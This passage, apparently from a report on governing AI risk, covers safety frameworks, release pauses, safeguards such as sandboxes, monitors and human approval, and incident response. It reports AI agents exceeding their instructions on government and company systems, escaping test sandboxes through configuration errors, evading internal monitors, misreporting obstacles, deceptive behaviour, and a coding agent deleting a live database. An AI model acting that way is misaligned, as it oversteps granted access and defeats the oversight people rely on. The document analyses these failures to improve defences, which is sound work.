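The numbers also depend on who pays for the damage. If the damage is 100 but the company would pay only 20 and the victims the rest, the value to the company is 16 and it releases at once, even though waiting is better for society.

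### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have committed in advance to rules about when to delay developing or releasing a model. They set out these rules in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and if it cannot, it should stop developing or releasing the model. Setting the rules beforehand is meant to make it harder for a company to talk itself into releasing a valuable model once it is ready.

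*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examines how much the safety policies of twelve companies commit them to. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

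| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe", which readers can interpret differently. Most companies also keep discretion over how to respond, writing that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often do not make clear who makes the final decision. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

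The scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the scoring involves judgement. Their standard is demanding, and they took it from an earlier proposal by one of them, Siméon Campos. The figure of 54% is harder to dismiss because it relies only on commitments that at least one of the companies has already made.

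The policies now have some legal force. Companies can use them to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines may also lead companies to word their frameworks vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

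OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a threshold can affect a release. In August 2026, the company slowed work on the model because its framework required stronger safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

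Reaching the threshold therefore led to a delay and to safeguards that OpenAI then judged sufficient. These included stricter isolation inside the company and monitoring whenever customers let the model use tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI produced much of the evidence on both sides and assessed it against its own rules.

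Another company may judge a similar danger differently. In August, Anthropic thought its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September, it had revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

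### Removing dangerous training material

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

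The removal was a sacrifice for a company that competes on test scores, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the increase in the score from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 points and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model as a programming tool.

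Removal may work better where the danger lies in specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less against a user who already has the right documents or an agent that can search for them.

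Training data matters especially for open-weight models, because users can remove most other safeguards. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, twelve days after the release, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private if it had discovered a problem. Afterwards it could not recall the copies, and anyone with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot alone decided what to remove and when to publish. The lower test score does not show how many attacks the removal will prevent.

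### Staged access

With staged access, a developer gives a system to a small group first and to others later if nothing goes wrong. Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations at first.

The two-period example can show the advantage. Suppose that the company gives the system to a share x of its customers in the first period, and that both earnings and damage are proportional to the number of customers. If this limited use reveals the truth, the company releases the system to everyone in the second period only if it is safe. The expected value is

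0.9 × (10x + 10) − 0.1 × 100x = 9 − x

With a tenth of the customers, this comes to 8.9, slightly less than the value of waiting if the company can learn the truth without a release. But some problems appear only in real use. In that case, waiting reveals nothing, and a small release is much better.

The calculation does not hold if the damage does not depend on how many people have access. One customer may be enough to start an epidemic, or one agent may break into a hospital's computers. If the unsafe system causes the full damage of 100 even with a tenth of the customers, the value falls from 8.9 to −0.1. Staged access is therefore a good way to find common, limited failures, but not rare, very large ones.

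The choice of customers also affects what the developer learns. Trusted organisations are unlikely to attack the system, so a first stage without attacks provides little evidence about how well it will withstand criminals. A developer can pay testers to act as attackers during this stage, but it has to judge how closely they resemble real ones. It also has to decide when to move to the next stage, under pressure from competitors and customers to hurry.

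### Government access before release

The US government now has a role in release decisions, although no law requires companies to seek its approval. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoids creating a licence. In principle, government experts can then look for dangers that the company missed or had no reason to look for, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

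In practice the government has gone further. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and wrote in the model's safety documentation that it had given the government the names of the participating partners. A company that has seen a competitor lose its most advanced models for more than two weeks may not feel free to refuse such a request.

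The arrangement can delay a model quickly, which is useful if the danger is real, but outsiders can't tell what evidence leads to a delay or what a company must show to end it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials could let a dangerous model through under political pressure, or hold back a harmless one because of a quarrel with its developer, and the public would have trouble recognising either case. Thirty days may also be too short. A delay is justified only if testing catches most unsafe systems, and a month of testing will do little to reveal failures that take years of use to appear.

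### The pauses of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Some had found keys to data held by the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Others had copied public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere. Within hours, the company paused the training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

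The following Monday OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports that The New York Times described it as a cancellation because of deceptive behaviour.

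Training resumed on 1 October, after about six days, and without internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger for the pause: a research model had exploited a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the break to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. During the exercise, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the error was a security risk, but updated versions came out only after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

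The benefit of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to determine. Another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed within a month, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its safety results. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety results OpenAI published with it. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring. Jain had not explained what "the bar" was, so outsiders cannot use that statement to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared it.

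OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when it was confident enough to continue. This lets the people with the most information act within hours, but they also have the most to lose from a long pause. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings.

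A pause at one company also does not slow the others. More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to the Inquirer, a newspaper in the Philippines. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for a slowdown. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. Without an agreement that other companies and countries can check, a company that pauses for long falls behind its competitors and may reduce the total risk only slightly.

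### Asking a court to intervene

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks an injunction, a court order that tells a defendant to do something or to stop doing it, whereas most lawsuits about dangerous products seek money for people who have already been harmed. If the plaintiffs succeed, a judge would take over part of the companies' decision-making about their AI systems.

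The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway. They point to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and they rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But the statements are opinions about the future, and the judge will need evidence about what the companies are doing now and why it is unlawful or unfair.

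California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, but a private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing money or property because of such a practice. This requirement is an obstacle for organisations whose main concern is a future catastrophe. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court made it easier to meet by holding that an organisation can count the staff time it diverts to fighting a practice as such a loss.

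The plaintiffs would also need an order that a company can follow and a court can enforce. An order not to train agents with open access to the internet is fairly easy to check, but an order not to release an unsafe model would leave the judge to decide how much risk is acceptable, with the same incomplete evidence that the developers have. Courts are also slow. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than eleven weeks, so an order about a particular model could easily arrive after the company had replaced it. An injunction would bind only the companies in the case, which do not include Moonshot.

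## Harm reduction: limiting damage while a system is running

Pauses and court orders will not keep every faulty system away from customers. Once such a system is running, the damage depends on how fast it causes harm and how long it continues. If the rate is steady,

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. After an update one evening, the agent starts paying people who have returned nothing, and the retailer loses $30,000 an hour. An accountant notices 23 hours later, and staff need another hour to find someone who can switch the agent off, by which time the retailer has lost $720,000. Stopping the agent within an hour of the first wrong payment would have limited the loss to $30,000.

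| What the retailer has in place | Time to detect | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 hours | 1 hour | $720,000 |
| A faster off switch | 23 hours | 1 minute | $690,500 |
| An alert and a faster off switch | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | $30,000 |
| A limit on refunds of $5,000 an hour | 23 hours | 1 hour | at most $120,000 |

The off switch alone hardly helps, because nearly all of the time goes on noticing the problem.

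The formula fails when the worst harm comes in the first second. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, also erased the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. No alert could have prevented the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, and later press reports said that PocketOS got the data back.

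TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the startup's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway, the startup's hosting provider, accepted the delete command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had access to a credential with broad permissions, which let it act outside the test environment. If a provider keeps deleted data for a few days before erasing it, a customer has time to notice the deletion and recover the data.

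The rate of harm may also rise. If the retailer's loss doubled every hour, starting with $30,000 in the first, five hours would cost $930,000 instead of $150,000. Some harm continues after the system has stopped, since switching off an agent that has published patients' records doesn't make them private again. Detection can take far longer than a day. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions that a Claude model's intrusion into another organisation's systems went undetected for months.

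### Permissions and isolation

Only measures already in place when the agent acts are useful against harm as fast as the PocketOS deletion. The most basic is to give the agent no more access than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire when the job is done. The software should check permission at every request, because a check at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

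To limit an agent's permissions, someone has to work out beforehand what its task requires. This is difficult because companies often choose an agent when they can't predict the steps. An agent with narrow permissions will sometimes get stuck on a harmless task and have to ask for help.

Narrow permissions also don't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives the example of a support agent that is allowed to look up individual customers. It retrieves 200 records, one authorised request at a time, and compiles them into a database that no employee would have permission to export. Every step is allowed, so someone has to look at the whole sequence to see the problem.

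Isolation limits the damage when an agent does something unexpected. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no connection to the systems it could damage. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants agents to have no write access to the logs of their own actions, so that investigators can trust the logs later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because people have to configure each new capability separately.

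A sandbox works only if the system inside it can't get out. TechTarget reports that several of the agents that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 used unintended openings, such as configuration errors. Isolation also can't prevent harm caused through the outputs a system is allowed to produce. A medical chatbot in a perfect sandbox can still tell a patient the wrong dose.

### Limits on spending and speed

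A rate limit caps the first term of the formula. The retailer's limit of $5,000 an hour reduces the loss over 24 hours from $720,000 to at most $120,000, even if nobody notices the fault sooner. A total budget limits the loss further, because if the agent can pay out only $50,000 before a person renews its budget, the loss stops there however long the fault lasts.

The payment system has to enforce the refund limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. The retailer also has to decide how high to set the limit. A low limit will delay genuine refunds when a product recall brings thousands of claims in a day, but a limit high enough for a recall offers little protection on an ordinary day.

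Limits work for things a computer can count, such as dollars, messages or deleted files, but it is not obvious how to set an hourly limit on bad advice. Limits also don't stop a single action that is small by the chosen measure but has serious effects. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to one command. Limits on individual agents can also fail when several agents are running. In another of Forrester's examples, company policy allows one contact per customer per day, but five agents for five product lines each contact the same person.

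### Human approval

A company can require a person's approval before an AI agent takes an action that cannot be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It says the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Approving an agent's actions takes time, and people get worse at it the more often they do it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.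 The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

These results call for some caution, because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects. But a refusal rate of 13.6% leaves a lot of room for error. More encouragingly, when Claude asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. It therefore seems sensible to save human approval for a few consequential decisions and let software handle the rest. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

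Even an attentive reviewer can judge a request only by what it describes. If a deletion request leaves out that the backups are on the same volume as the data, it may look routine.

### Alerts and automatic stops

Monitoring shortens the time it takes to detect a problem. It requires reliable records of what the agent does, some idea of its normal behaviour, and a person or program with the power to act on an alert. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) specifies that an alarm must trigger this action within the time available. An alert that arrives after 45 minutes is of little use at three in the morning if the only person who can stop the agent is asleep.

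The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and one genuine alarm every 11 days. Staff who have dismissed 1,100 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but also means it misses more harmful actions.

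Monitoring misses whatever looks normal and whatever the company doesn't record. Even at OpenAI, some training runs were unmonitored until evaluators pointed this out. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, the time to detect is the least certain number in the formula.

An automatic stop removes the wait for a person, but it also interrupts useful work whenever the alarm is false. A company can compare the two costs. If a false stop costs the retailer $2,000 in lost work and a justified one saves an hour's loss of $30,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance p that the alarm is genuine satisfies

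p × 30,000 > (1 − p) × 2,000

This holds for any p above 6.25%, or one in 16. The retailer should therefore accept many unnecessary stops. A hospital whose agent schedules operations might reach a different answer, because an unnecessary stop can hurt patients.

A safeguard can stop some of a system's actions without shutting the system down. Claude Code's automatic check blocks individual actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Other systems could reduce an agent's permissions as soon as it does something unusual.

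A stop mechanism has to work from outside the agent and cover whatever the agent has already started, which may include other agents doing part of the task and payments waiting in a queue. Cancelling the agent's credentials stops more of this activity than closing its program does. No provider can stop the copies of an open-weight model that other people run. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

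### What a second layer is worth

Since every measure misses something, companies combine several. If one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and a second also misses 10%, together they miss 1% if they fail independently. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value depends heavily on whether it fails independently of the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases.

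Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the independence of safeguards on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Some were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Another was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The counts in Anthropic's experiment allow the same calculation for a human tester and the automatic check.

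| Pair of layers | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Human tester and automatic check | 86.4% and 11.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

To be useful, a second safeguard has to be reasonably good and miss different cases from the first. Adding the second judge halved the misses, while adding the rules cut them by nearly 90%, even though the rules were the weaker safeguard on their own. The human tester's failures were nearly independent of the automatic check's, but the tester missed so much that using both was hardly better than using the automatic check alone.

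Yang also found that testing a layer on its own can be misleading. Adding rules about cloud services lowered the rule list's miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had let through, so the rules and judges combined missed just as much as before.

These results come from prepared test cases in which nobody adapted their attacks to the safeguards, so the joint miss rate against a determined attacker could be much higher. The rules missed 52.9% of one set of cases from a field they did not target. It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Some cases may be hard for all of them, and Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the overlap to difficulty, depending on the method. Similar training may explain some of the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models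 become more capable, which is a problem for companies that plan to have AI systems check one another.

More layers also mean more interruptions. If two layers each independently block 1% of harmless actions by mistake, together they will block about 2%.

Layers can share a weakness that has nothing to do with AI. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the original data. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks together. The outage made robotaxis more likely to need remote staff and made those staff harder to reach.

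### Safe fallback states

When a system detects a fault or can't determine what to do, it can switch to a fallback state, a simple behaviour that its designers consider safe. An office agent might stop and hand the task to a person, and a driverless car might pull over. The drawback is that the work stops. The fallback also has to be safe in the actual circumstances, which the system may have identified incorrectly, and enough people have to be available to take over.

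Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran short of remote staff during the San Francisco power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move one before they could free the next. Stopping may be safe for a single car but a poor plan for a whole fleet. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and later announced an update to help them cross such junctions more decisively.

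### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also injure someone directly. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses two investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what followed. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because a wheel had begun to slip. She survived with severe injuries.

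The investigators found that the collision detection software had classified the event as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, and Cruise's designers had automated that response. The robotaxi industry calls the stopped position at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", though it does not guarantee minimal risk. The software had lost track of the woman just before the impact and never identified her under the car, even though a side camera showed her legs throughout.

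Cruise had remote staff in Arizona as a second layer. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. Waiting can block traffic, and Cruise had drawn heavy criticism because its stranded cars had repeatedly done so in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. But a few seconds of blocked traffic is a minor problem when a car has just hit something that its software treats as possibly a person.

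Cruise emphasised that the other driver had caused the accident. This was true of the first collision, but road users will always make mistakes, and a robotaxi has to deal with the results. American law already holds car makers to a similar standard. Under the crashworthiness doctrine, they can be liable when a car's bad design makes injuries in a crash worse.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that after some collisions a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary", particularly if the person was low on the ground. Krisher (2023) reported that the new software would keep cars stationary in similar cases. California had already suspended the company's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the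 accident. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Other companies still had difficulty with the moments after a collision. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary robotaxi owned by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, and fell beside it. The robotaxi started to move, then stopped without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to the software, which at very low speeds could lose track of a person lying right next to the car. Zoox paused its driverless cars everywhere and resumed on 21 May, after updating the software in all its cars on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

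According to Carrier Management (2025), the Zoox update improves the tracking of people nearby and prevents the car from moving when someone is close. Zoox cars also have a separate system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff. These changes address what went wrong in the Cruise accident, since a car that cannot locate a fallen person should not move. Staying put is not always safe, for example if the car is on fire or on a railway crossing, so engineers still have to decide when the car may move anyway.

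### Protecting the likely targets

All of these measures depend on whoever runs the AI system, and a criminal with an open-weight model won't install any of them. Sibenco notes in a summary of government guidance that even organisations that use no AI agents may face attackers who do. Potential targets therefore need their own protection, which works whatever model the attacker uses.

Much of harm reduction is ordinary computer security. *Patching* means installing updates that repair known flaws. *Hardening* means giving an intruder less to exploit, such as by removing unneeded software, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and separating the payroll system from the machines that run the factory. The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations should have strong authentication, minimal access rights and a rehearsed response plan, among other things, before they introduce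 AI agents. In separate advice to security staff, the Directorate (2026) writes that AI can improve their defences but cannot replace these fundamentals.

Patching is prevention if it keeps an intruder out. Separating systems is harm reduction, because it limits how far an intruder can go once inside. A backup that is disconnected from the network also helps with recovery, and it would protect against a mistaken agent as well as a criminal.

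Organisations also need to install security updates quickly, because a published update can reveal the flaw to attackers and leave anyone who hasn't installed it more exposed than before. As AI systems find flaws quickly, there will be more updates to install. A hospital can't restart all of its equipment every week, and some older machines no longer receive updates, so it may have to isolate those machines instead. Some of the organisations with the most to protect lack the staff for this work. Governments that want to reduce the damage from AI attacks could start by paying for it at hospitals and water companies, and for repairs to widely used free software that volunteers maintain.

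A criminal can use a cloned voice to persuade an employee to transfer money, and patching does not stop this. A bank can reduce that risk by holding unusually large transfers for a day and calling the customer back on a number it already has. The delay annoys customers with urgent payments, but it gives people time to notice a fraud before the money is gone.

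## Post-incident mitigation: reducing lasting damage

After a fraudulent transfer has gone through or a file has reached a stranger, people can often still prevent much of the later loss. For example, a stolen password is useless to a thief once its owner has changed it. How much loss people can prevent depends on how soon they learn of the event and on what the companies involved prepared beforehand.

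### The steps of a response

Suppose the customer-records agent from the earlier example starts attaching one customer's file to e-mails meant for another. The company that runs the agent, the software supplier that built and sold it, and the developer that hosts the underlying model each have a part in limiting the damage.

| Step | Who acts | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and escalate | The company's help desk, then the manager on duty | A rule for when a complaint about the agent is urgent, and a number that someone answers at night |
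| Stop further harm | The company; the supplier, if other customers have the same agent | A named person with authority to shut the agent down |
| Preserve records | All three businesses | Logs that the agent cannot alter, kept for long enough |
| Notify those affected | The company, which knows its customers | Current contact details and a list of legal deadlines |
| Restore systems | The company's technical staff | Backups that staff have practised restoring |
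| Correct or withdraw the model | The developer, or the supplier if its software is at fault | An earlier version that has passed current tests |
| Investigate | All three, with outsiders if the harm is serious | Contracts that give each access to the others' logs |
| Compensate | Whichever business is responsible, or its insurer | Insurance, and records of who lost what |
| Change practice | Managers at all three, and regulators | Someone who checks that the promised changes happen |

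The first complaint will probably look like an ordinary clerical mistake. Staff have to confirm the fault by checking whether the agent sent other files to the wrong people, and this may take hours. If pausing the agent would cause little disruption, they can pause it before checking.

Stopping the harm can destroy evidence. Restarting an agent may erase its working memory, and replacing the model removes what investigators want to study. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Freshfields gives examples from the European Commission's guidance, such as replacing components, overwriting datasets and disabling monitoring tools. Cancelling the agent's credentials avoids most of the conflict, because it stops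 the agent without changing it.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants providers to keep records continuously because it considers early signs of an incident easily lost or overwritten before the provider hears of it. For an AI agent, these records should include the version of the model, its instructions, what it read and every action it took. Running the same prompt again may not reproduce the fault, because a language model's output is partly random. But detailed logs also contain customers' private data, which the company has to protect for as long as it keeps them.

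Prosecutors may want the records too. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that on 3 August 2026, 15 American state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve everything connected with its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August. A company that deletes logs every 30 days has to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, without waiting for such a request.

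Restoring data is fairly simple if the damage was sudden. But if an agent has been altering records wrongly for three weeks, the last clean backup is three weeks old, and restoring it would erase three weeks of genuine work. Staff then have to use the log of the agent's actions to undo its changes one by one.

The investigation has to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the supplier's software or the company's own address list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, calls for an analysis of the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Compensation often has to wait for these findings, but a victim who has lost a month's wages may need an interim payment before anyone has settled who is responsible. If the losses exceed what the businesses and their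 insurers can pay, victims may depend on a public compensation fund.

### What can be called back

A provider can bring back a hosted model it has withdrawn. The US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and they returned on 1 July. If the decision was a mistake, it deprived customers of the models for 19 days. A provider can also replace a faulty version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025, a few days after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users excessively.

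Withdrawing a model affects only future use. If a hosted model has written insecure code for 5,000 businesses, switching it off leaves that code running. But the provider knows who its customers are and can warn them, as a car maker writes to the owners of a defective car.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including by ordering recalls, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A recall order can stop only the official distribution of an open-weight model. The developer can take the files off its website, ask other sites to do the same and publish a corrected version. Careful users will probably switch to the corrected version, but criminals who prefer the old one will keep it.

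Likely targets then have to defend themselves, for example by repairing the flaws that the model can exploit. A hospital and its software supplier pay for this, although they had no say in publishing the model.

People cannot make leaked data secret again, but they can make some of it useless. A bank can replace a card number, and a company can cancel a password. But nobody can replace a diagnosis, a fingerprint, or a home address that the victim was hiding from a violent former partner. To reduce the harm in such cases, a court may order websites to take the material down, and the company may pay for a move or for help with identity theft.

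Human rights law defines remedies for losses that cannot be undone, such as a death. The United Nations' *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005), written for victims of gross violations of human rights, lists restitution, which puts victims back where they were, along with compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition. Satisfaction includes establishing and publishing the facts, and a public apology. If an AI system's bad advice kills a patient, restitution is impossible, but the family can receive money, a truthful account of what happened and evidence that the developer has corrected the fault. The account and the correction depend on the records investigators need, so a company that has lost its logs may be unable to provide either.

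The Commission's code defines an incident as "resolved" when the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company can therefore correctly report an incident as resolved even when the harm is irreparable, such as a death.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

The response described so far depends largely on companies acting voluntarily. Some laws also require them to report incidents to a public authority, though not all of these duties are in force yet.

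| | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Providers of the system | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
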